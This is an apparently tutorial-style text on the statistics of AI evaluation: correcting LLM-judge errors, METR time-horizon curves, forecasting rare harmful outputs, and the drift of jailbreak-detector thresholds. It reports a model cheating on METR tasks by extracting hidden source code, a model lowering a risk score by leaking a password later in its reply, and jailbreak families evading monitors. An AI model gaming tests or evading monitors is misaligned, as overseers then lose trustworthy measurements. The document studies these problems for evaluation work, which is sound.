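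Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that no method beats PPI++ when labels are yes or no. In their simulations of a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.60, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++. They also estimated how often people on Arena preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and human labels for 10% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide on average, compared with 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen.

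Those judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The textbook formula gives an interval about 25 points wide for the 40 to 50 human labels in each comparison, without any judge. PPI++ limited the damage from a bad judge, but there is no sign that the judge made the estimates more precise.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) fit the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, keeping each error rate inside a 75% credible interval calculated from a few human labels. This lowered the mean squared error by up to 9% compared with methods that treat all outputs alike, so the typical error fell by up to about 5%. Fitting separate rates for outputs grouped by the judge's confidence lowered the mean squared error by up to 30% compared with the best alternative.

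Unlike Rogan–Gladen, PPI fails if the share of harmful outputs in the human-labelled sample differs from the share in the outputs being evaluated. Of the team's original 100 replies, 20 were harmful. The judge missed four of those and wrongly flagged four harmless ones. These errors cancel, so PPI would leave the judge's 12% uncorrected, whereas Rogan–Gladen gives 9.3% from the same labels. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason. They simulated label shift, where the share of each class changes but the judge's error rates stay the same, and found that PPI was biased while Rogan–Gladen was not.

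### Reusing error rates on a new model

When the team replaces its assistant, the judge can label 10,000 new replies cheaply, but new human labels are expensive. PPI needs them because its correction applies only to the model whose outputs people labelled. Rogan–Gladen can do without them only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both models, in which case the team can keep the old sensitivity and specificity and enter just the new flagged share. Those rates might differ if, for instance, the new assistant writes harmful advice in a more professional tone that the judge misses more often, or discusses dangerous subjects safely in ways that the judge wrongly flags.

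Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the error that reuse introduces:

bias = [θ × ΔSe − (1 − θ) × ΔSp] / J

J is the old value, θ is the new model's true rate, and ΔSe and ΔSp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the new model minus those on the old one. If specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.92 while sensitivity stays the same, the team reports 9.3% when the true rate is 5.6%. More judge labels, or more human labels on the old model, would not reduce this bias.

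Using the old model's human labels in PPI++ doesn't avoid the problem. The estimate would have to start from the old model's failure rate and add λ times the difference between the shares of outputs the judge flags on the two models. If the judge's error rates are the same on both models, that difference equals J times the difference in true failure rates, so λ has to be 1/J to recover the new model's failure rate. Fiedler shows that the estimate is then identical to Rogan–Gladen.

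Fiedler tested reuse on answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, where the correct answers are known. A judge read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Sensitivity here is therefore the share of correct answers that the judge marked correct. The reused error rates were the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

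| Subject and judge | J for Gemma / Qwen | True gap | Raw judge | Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's rates | Rogan–Gladen, separate rates | PPI++, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 / 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 / 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 / 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
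| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 / 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |

With reused rates, all four comparisons wrongly favoured Qwen, and every 95% interval excluded zero. When the correction uses the same error rates for both models, the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J, so reuse always makes the gap larger and can never reverse a wrong sign. In biology, the raw gap was already wrong because Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's.

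Estimating error rates separately for each model removed the confident mistakes but used twice as many labels, and in biology the intervals were too wide to be useful (−64 to +53 points for Mistral Large). PPI++ used the same number of labels as the reused correction, split between the two models. It did best overall but still overstated Gemma's lead in biology by about ten points. All the estimates for a subject rely on one random split of the questions, so an unlucky split could account for part of that error.

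These judges are a hard test because a low J magnifies any difference in error rates. Some of their apparent errors may be correct judgments, since a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning that a judge is right to reject. Reuse can also help when estimating one model's accuracy rather than comparing two. Mistral Large marked 72% of Gemma's law answers as correct when 33% were, and correcting with Qwen's error rates gave an estimate of 35%. But the 95% interval ran from 0% to 65%, so the estimate was this close partly by luck.

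Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and checking whether the difference is close to zero. A large difference, as in biology, is a clear warning, but a small one is only weak evidence that J can be reused across models. In maths, the intervals for the difference included zero for both judges, yet reusing J still gave a confident result in the wrong direction.

Checking properly that the old error rates still hold also takes many human labels. In the team's example, the bias stays below one point only if the judge's specificity on the new model is within about 0.8 points of the old value, and measuring specificity that precisely takes roughly 2,700 human labels on harmless replies. With PPI++ and 10,000 judge labels, about 2,000 human labels on the new model's replies would be enough to estimate the failure rate itself to within one point. Once people are labelling those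 replies, it makes more sense to use the labels for PPI++ than to justify reusing old error rates. The exception is a team that has measured the same judge on many earlier models and found stable error rates, because it has some reason to expect similar rates on the next model.

Error rates can also differ between kinds of input. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) used an LLM judge to decide whether items recommended by language models were in a given catalogue. Compared with human labels, the judge was wrong on 2.3% of films from MovieLens, 7.5% of businesses from Yelp and 21.8% of toys from Amazon. These rates differ too much for one correction to fit all three, so Ravikumar corrected each catalogue separately. This split the 201 human labels three ways, and only three of the labelled MovieLens titles were outside the catalogue. For three of the four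 models tested, the corrected share of MovieLens titles outside the catalogue was negative.

Ravikumar attributes this to having only three labels in one class, far too few to estimate how often the judge recognises a title that is not in the catalogue. The published figures suggest that the larger class contributed too. They imply that the judge made one mistake on the 43 labelled MovieLens titles, rejecting one of the 40 that were in the catalogue. Its estimated false-positive rate is therefore 2.5%, which is higher than the share of titles it flagged for three of the models (0.6%, 1.2% and 2.0%). Without that mistake, none of the corrected rates would have been negative.

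Some studies reuse error rates because they have no alternative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 pairs of comments from peer reviews and applied them to 65,704 pairs. None of the 164 pairs had two comments written by people, and the paper describes the assumption that the rates carry over as "plausible but untested". Other studies treat the corrected figure as secondary. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents stay within the limits set for a task. Its main results are the violations that software can verify and an uncorrected estimate that adds the judge's verdicts. It reports the corrected rate as a sensitivity analysis.

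A team without fresh human labels can do something similar by publishing the raw rate with corrected rates for a range of plausible error rates. In the example, a specificity between 0.92 and 0.97 gives a corrected harm rate between 5.6% and 11.7%, before allowing for changes in sensitivity.

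## Fitting a curve and reading it beyond the data

Teams sometimes need answers about cases where they have little or no data. For example, they may want to know whether an agent could handle a job that would take a person two days, or how often a failure that never appeared in 3,000 tests will appear in a hundred million conversations. The usual approach is to fit a curve to the data they have and read off the value they need.

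Fitting a curve helps when there are few results at the level of difficulty being estimated. METR, an organisation in Berkeley that measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks, has a suite of 228 tasks, of which only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. If a model completed 15 of those 31, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate would run from 32% to 65%, even if the tasks were independent. Fitting a two-parameter curve to all 228 tasks lets results on one-hour tasks help to estimate the success rate at eight hours. But that estimate depends partly on the shape of the curve, and past the longest task there are no results with which to correct a wrong shape.

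### METR's time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. Length means the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. METR typically runs a model eight times on each task and fits the curve

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of t, so the odds of success are (h/t)^β. Doubling a task's length halves the odds when β = 1 and cuts them by about a third when β = 0.6.

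For each model separately, software finds the h and β that maximise

Σ w [S ln P + (1 − S) ln(1 − P)]

where S is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded. The weight w is 1/√m for a task from a family of m similar tasks. A family of 16 therefore counts as four tasks, a compromise between treating its members as independent and treating them as copies of one another. For the confidence interval, METR resamples the roughly 80 families, then the tasks within them, then the attempts, and refits the curve each time.

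Solving the curve for t gives the length at which the model succeeds with probability p:

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, close to METR's fit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, it is about 1.2 hours.

The same formula gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, which isn't a credible figure. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. Even the 80% horizon isn't measured separately, because two parameters determine the whole curve. A model that gets better at very long tasks can get a lower 80% horizon, because its new successes flatten the curve.

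### How far the analysis moves the answer

In March 2026, METR published a re-analysis of its estimates. It had found an error in its software, a penalty on β² that made every curve too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Another test shows how much the slope matters. METR altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon rose to just over 2 hours. The next table compares the two curves, using slopes calculated from these rounded horizons.

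| Task length | Actual record (h = 12 hours, β = 0.6) | No failures under 15 minutes (h = 9 hours, β = 0.92) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 88% |
| 5 hours | 63% | 63% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 25% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 17% | 6% |

The curves agree at about five hours and separate on both sides. A failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, ten times as much as a failure where it predicts 50%. A few failures on trivial tasks therefore flatten the curve, and a flatter curve through the same point at five hours crosses 50% later. Opus 4.6 was the only model whose 50% horizon fell substantially in this test, probably because its horizon was closest to the end of the suite, where there are few long tasks to constrain the curve.

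Other reasonable changes also shortened the horizon. The figures for the shared slope and the Weibull curve are worked back from METR's published percentages.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 11 h 59 min |
| Weibull survival curve | about 11 h 10 min |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Standard curve, adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
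| Standard curve, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained on them. Leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by 5–10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. The drop came almost entirely from the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research problems. Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor on four of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR suspects the result just shows how much a handful of tasks can affect a horizon estimate.

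Task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. Only five of the 31 longest tasks have measured human times. The tasks with the longest estimated lengths are mostly overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To estimate the effect, METR added extra noise to the lengths, measured how the horizon grew, and extrapolated the trend back to zero noise. This extrapolation is itself unreliable, because adding about as much noise as the lengths already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. A cruder check, capping all lengths at eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10–15%.

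### Choosing between curves

If several curves are plausible, a natural test is how well each predicts results that weren't used to fit it. METR left out one task family at a time, refitted the curve for a given model, and compared its predictions with the model's results on the missing family. Leaving out single tasks would have made the test too easy, because similar tasks from the same family would have stayed in the data.

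The logistic curve with one slope for all models predicted best, by both squared error and log loss. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently added more error than it removed. The standard curve, the Weibull curve and a local regression with no fixed shape did about equally well.

This is a good argument for the shared slope within the suite's range of task lengths, but a weaker one for the 8-hour horizon it gives Opus 4.6. Most omitted families have lengths that other families also cover, so the test mainly measures how well a fit interpolates between known results. A shared slope also assumes that a model near the upper end of the range follows the pattern of weaker models, whose success rates fall well within it. And no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so leaving out a family can't test predictions beyond that length.

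METR notes that the alternative horizons generally stay inside its confidence intervals, and it considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. But the intervals are very wide. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The bootstrap also refits the same kind of curve every time, so the interval does not account for the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape.

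Changing the task suite had already changed the estimated horizons substantially. When METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time of horizons since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the old and new horizons measure slightly different things.

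### Readings at the end of the suite

A task suite can put an upper limit on a model's time horizon only if it contains tasks the model fails. Once the model solves most of the longest tasks, hardly any data rule out a much longer horizon. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its online tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

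A month later, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual agent software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The horizon depends on how METR scores such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
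| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement. Two of them lie well beyond the longest task in the suite, and the upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, so the resulting estimate depended on the curve's shape instead. To judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, METR used evidence from outside the suite, namely other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

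Other METR evaluations since then have relied on individual tasks. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) ran capability tests on five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to speed up the training of a small language model. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described capabilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure. Results on a few tasks don't depend on a fitted curve, but they can't give a success rate for tasks of other lengths.

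### Forecasting rare behaviours

Safety teams extrapolate in a similar way from evaluations with no failures. After 1,000 clean queries, the zero-failure bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, which allows 300,000 failures in 100 million queries. To say more, a team needs to know how close the clean queries came to failing.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get that information from a query's elicitation probability, p. This is the chance that a model's answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that draws a refusal almost every time may still draw a harmful answer once in a million samples, and that number varies from query to query even when no test fails. The method has four steps:

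1. Estimate p for each of m evaluation queries.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to find the score that one query in n exceeds, −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability.

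The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel, the logarithm of the share of draws above a given score falls in a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, partly by analogy with how smoothly language models improve with more training. The theory doesn't imply that ψ belongs to that type, or that 1,000 queries reach far enough into the tail for the line to hold.

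Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁶. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of three-quarters. Extrapolating along a straight line assumes that it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of queries | Forecast probability of failure for the riskiest query |
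|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 |

Extending the line beyond the data magnifies small measurement errors. If the second measurement had been 1 in 2.5 million, the forecast for a million queries would be 1 in 1,900.

A failure can become likely over many queries even when no single query is very risky. If query i has an elicitation probability of pᵢ, the chance of at least one failure over n queries is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ). For 100,000 queries with an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000 each, that chance is 63%.

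### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. For each of 19 substances, they had a language model write 100,000 queries and measured the probability that the tested model would reply to each with one particular harmful sentence. They split the queries into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then used the evaluation sets to forecast the highest such probability in the deployment sets.

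The straight-line forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 250, and was too low 72% of the time. Increasing the number of evaluation queries from 100 to 1,000 cut the straight-line forecasts' average error from a factor of about 100 to about 20.

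A normal distribution can match the bulk of the data and still get the tail wrong, partly because ordinary queries determine its fit. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking and similar answers under different system prompts. The straight line did better than the normal distribution on individual questions, but the two methods had similar errors on scores that combined ten questions.

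The fixed sentence is a convenient stand-in for harmful advice because a single pass through the model gives its exact probability. A model can word the same harmful advice in many ways, so measuring how often it gives that advice takes repeated sampling. In a test that sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts of the highest probability were off by only 0.17 orders of magnitude. The probabilities in this test were much higher than those of the fixed sentence, which leaves less room for large errors on a logarithmic scale.

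Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a cheaper way to measure small elicitation probabilities. They alter a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more readily, sample k answers from the altered model, and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

p̂ = (1/k) Σ [P_original(answer) / P_altered(answer)] × (1 if harmful, 0 if not)

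With 500 samples, this method can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling with 500 samples would find no harmful answers 95% of the time. The method needs access to the model's weights, and any errors the LLM judge makes in labeling answers carry over into the estimate.

Angell and colleagues also had a language model reword 309 harmful queries, 25 times each, without trying to trick the target model. Rewording alone could change the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading prejudice, Microsoft's Phi-4 had a probability of about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful rewording. An evaluation set can therefore cover the right topics and still miss phrasings with a high elicitation probability.

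### Three ways the straight line fails

The forecasts by Jones and colleagues erred mostly on the high side, but a team can't count on that. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain why by splitting the forecast's error into three parts.

The method assumes that about one query in 1,000 would exceed the highest of 1,000 scores. The true fraction varies from sample to sample and, on the logarithmic scale of the fit, is lower on average. As a result, the fitted line is usually too steep and the forecast too high. The distribution of this error differs between models only in scale.

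The forecast is too high if scores in the tail thin out faster than the straight line assumes, and too low if they thin out more slowly.

A dangerous kind of query may be too rare to appear in the evaluation but common enough to appear in deployment. The curve is then fitted only to the other queries, so the forecast is too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They took prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example they picked to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. The evaluation and deployment prompts came from the same collection, so the forecasts failed even without a change in users.

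Their remedy is to train the model so that its highest scores are easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split prompts into a small set and a large one, forecast the highest scores in the large set from the small one, and adjusted the model to reduce the error. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut it by a factor of 3.2. They argue for changing the model because no forecaster that uses only common inputs can succeed if scores on those inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones. But they acknowledge that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. They checked longer replies in one version of the game and found no leaks.

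### Checks that work inside the record

A team that relies on a fitted curve can easily check how much its estimate depends on the curve's shape. It can refit with other shapes that predict held-out data about equally well, and report the range of estimates. It can also alter data far from the value it wants to estimate and see whether the estimate changes. A 12-hour horizon shouldn't depend on tasks that take under 15 minutes. If it does, the estimate relies on the curve holding across a range where nobody has checked it. Removing one group of cases at a time, as METR did with its public tasks, shows whether the estimate depends on a handful of results.

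Holding out the extreme end of the record is a more demanding test than holding out randomly chosen cases, and it is closer to how the team will use the curve. A team could fit METR's curve to tasks shorter than four hours and predict the longer ones, or fit the tail to 100 queries and predict the highest score among another 900. This can reveal curvature that a random holdout would miss, but only within the range of the record.

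### What refitting cannot reveal

Suppose that one user query in 10,000 is of an unfamiliar kind on which the model fails half the time. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of these. If it contains none, refitting the curve or splitting the data will give the same results as if the dangerous kind did not exist. In the invented example, the team would forecast that the riskiest of a million queries has a 1 in 340 chance of causing a failure. But those million queries would include about 100 of the dangerous kind, which alone would cause about 50 failures.

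An error that affects every measurement in the same way is just as hard to detect. In METR's model, success depends only on t/h, the ratio of task length to horizon. If every task length in the suite were recorded as twice its true value, the curve would fit equally well, and the estimated horizon would also be twice its true value. Only timing more people on the tasks would reveal the mistake.

Past data also cannot show that future cases will resemble them. Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they made this true in their tests by splitting one pool of queries. They point out that real attackers may adapt to the model. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew their evaluation sets only from the mildest family of attacks on the password, and their deployment sets from the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.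 They also prove that even a tiny difference between the two distributions, by standard measures of distance, can produce an arbitrarily large forecast error once deployment is large enough. This is because a few unusual queries can make up the entire tail of a distribution while barely changing it overall.

The corresponding assumption for time horizons is that METR's tasks resemble the work someone wants to delegate. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for its software tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentary from November 2026, argues that OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI show much shorter horizons than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. The company data cover messier work, so METR's curves could still be right for METR's tasks, but the gap is a reason not to apply them to research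 inside a company without further evidence.

Some methods avoid extrapolation by searching for rare failures. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that this usually shows how a model fails but not how probable the failure is, and that even simulating deployment on realistic prompts loses precision when failures are rare enough. It proposes searching for severe failures while tracking their probability under a stated distribution of prompts. This replaces an assumption about the tail's shape with one about what users will type, which a team can at least compare with real traffic after launch.

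Adding cases near the edge of the data makes the estimate depend less on the fitted curve. When METR increased its tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. If a team can't collect such cases, reporting a lower bound at the end of the data is safer than reporting an extrapolated estimate.

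## How fitted thresholds fail when inputs or models change

An alarm threshold stays where the team put it, but the scores on either side of it can move. Suppose harmless prompts have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 2.33 gives an FPR of 1%. If the mean becomes μ and the standard deviation becomes σ, the rate becomes

FPR = 1 − Φ((2.33 − μ)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Raising the mean by 0.5 takes the FPR to 3.4%. Widening the spread to 1.3 while leaving the mean alone takes it to 3.7%, and both changes together take it to 8.0%. With 100,000 harmless prompts a day, the team would go from 1,000 false alarms to 8,000.

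The damage depends on the target:

| Change in harmless scores | 5% target | 1% target | 0.1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean up by 0.5 | 12.6% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| Spread up to 1.3 | 10.3% | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| Both | 18.9% | 8.0% | 2.3% |

Stricter targets have a larger relative increase in false alarms, because a normal curve falls off proportionally faster further from its centre. The combined change multiplies a 5% false-alarm rate by about 4 and a 0.1% rate by about 23, though the 5% rate still rises by more percentage points.

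None of this has to change the AUROC, because scores that all move together keep their order. In the earlier example, harmful prompts score around 3, also with a standard deviation of 1. If every score x, harmful or harmless, becomes 1.3x + 0.5, the TPR rises from 75% to 94%, so the monitor catches more harm but overwhelms its reviewers with false alarms. If every score falls by 0.5 instead, the FPR drops to 0.2% and the TPR drops to 57%. This second failure is harder to notice because reviewers don't see the attacks that the monitor misses.

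### Different users

Tehabsim and colleagues measured how detectors' FPRs change when thresholds fitted on curated prompts are applied to real ones. They set each threshold for a 5% FPR on 200 Dolly prompts, then applied it to harmless prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real chatbot traffic. Four of their detectors use the internals of a chat model. MTK compares a prompt, layer by layer, with a stored bank of harmless and malicious examples, GradSafe compares gradients, HiddenDetect checks the model's hidden states for signs of refusal, and the fourth is a linear probe. A fifth detector, windowed perplexity, measures only how improbable the text is. The table gives the FPR on ToxicChat.

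| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could push the rate to about 9%. Sixteen of the 20 combinations exceeded that. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 exceeded the 5% target.

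The thresholds were too low because Dolly prompts score lower than real ones. For MTK and the linear probe, this is partly because the harmless examples used to build the detector included other Dolly prompts, so the calibration prompts scored unusually low. This overlap can't be the whole explanation, since windowed perplexity uses no stored examples and its rate was still 12% to 17%. A team can easily repeat the mistake by training a probe on some prompts from a dataset and calibrating on the rest. This satisfies the order-statistic rule's requirement that calibration cases play no part in training, but the resulting guarantee covers only that dataset.

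Some of the alarms counted as false on WildChat may have been correct, because software rather than people labelled those prompts harmless. But removing the prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak made little difference. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either.

Harmless curated prompts can also score high enough to trigger false alarms. *SALLIE* (2026) introduces a detector for jailbreaks and for malicious instructions hidden in text or images. The version built on Google's Gemma model had to keep its false positive rate at or below 0.1% on validation data. On test text the rate was 6%, and most of the false alarms came from harmless prompts in Dolly and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. On test images it raised no false alarms but missed 29% of attacks.

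### What recalibration reveals about detection

A threshold that is too low also inflates the detection rate. With its Dolly threshold, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks on Llama-2 across twelve published jailbreak families. When Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold on ToxicChat prompts instead, the FPR fell to 5.4% and average detection fell to 57.0%. The same change lowered GradSafe's detection rate on Mistral from 75.4% to 35.0%.

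Results differ widely between families, which the averages don't show. The next table gives MTK's AUROC and TPR for four of the twelve families, with thresholds set for 5% on real-user prompts.

| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0.942 / 11% | 0.918 / 0.2% | 0.981 / 100% | 0.850 / 3% |
| Zulu | 0.902 / 3% | 0.975 / 75% | 0.958 / 69% | 0.866 / 11% |
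| AutoDAN | 0.969 / 94% | 0.984 / 96% | 0.925 / 11% | 0.961 / 74% |
| PAIR | 0.936 / 77% | 0.956 / 83% | 0.977 / 91% | 0.939 / 73% |
| Average of all twelve | 0.935 / 57% | 0.962 / 74% | 0.943 / 61% | 0.912 / 55% |

On Llama-2, MTK ranks SAA and PAIR attacks about equally well but catches 11% of SAA attacks and 77% of PAIR attacks. The SAA scores are bunched just below the threshold, so detection of SAA attacks jumps from 11% to 100% as the false positive rate rises from 5.4% to 7.6%. A threshold fitted on 200 prompts could land at either end of that range by chance. At a 1% false positive budget, no detector that reads model internals caught more than 42% of attacks on average.

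A team that finds such a gap may want to add examples of the missed attack to the detector, but this changes every score again. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 1,600 stored examples with SAA-like ones and recalibrated, detection of SAA on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same replacement lowered detection of SAA from 44% to 32% and average detection of the other families from 47% to 10%.

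### A new model under the same probe

Shire and Kim kept the prompts fixed and changed the model. They took 16 public updates of open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters. For each update, they trained a probe on the old model's activations, set its threshold for a 1% FPR, and applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the new model. They tested two of the updates on two datasets, for 18 cases in total. They set each threshold using 1,000 or 5,000 harmless prompts and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits of the prompts, so the figures don't depend on a single calibration set.

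The FPR rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B replaced the base version. The AUROC fell from 0.9170 to 0.9112, and it changed by at most 0.0058 in every case. If the scores were normally distributed, an FPR rise this large would require their mean to shift by 1.3 standard deviations, or by 0.5 if the standard deviation also grew to about 1.8 times its original value.

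The table gives the new FPR as a multiple of the old one. "Instruct" versions are trained to follow instructions. For the two updates tested on two datasets, the table shows results from the first. On the second, the multiples at the 1% target were 9.5 for Mistral and 2.1 for Llama 3.

| Update | Phase | FPR multiple, 1% target | FPR multiple, 5% target | TPR at 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
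| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 1 | 17.4 | 5.2 | 40% → 79% |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 1 | 6.8 | 3.0 | 41% → 68% |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1 8B, base | 1 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 42% → 57% |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to instruct | 1 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 38% → 57% |
| Llama 3 8B, base to instruct | 1 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 42% → 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base to instruct | 1 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 41% → 54% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct | 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 37% → 43% |
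| OLMo 2 7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 2 | 5.9 | 3.7 | 71% → 90% |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1 8B, instruct | 2 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 77% → 84% |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, instruct | 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 73% → 74% |
| Qwen2 7B to Qwen2.5 7B, instruct | 2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 74% → 70% |
| Four later training steps of OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 | 2 | 0.8 to 1.1 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 83% → 78–84% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 74% → 37% |

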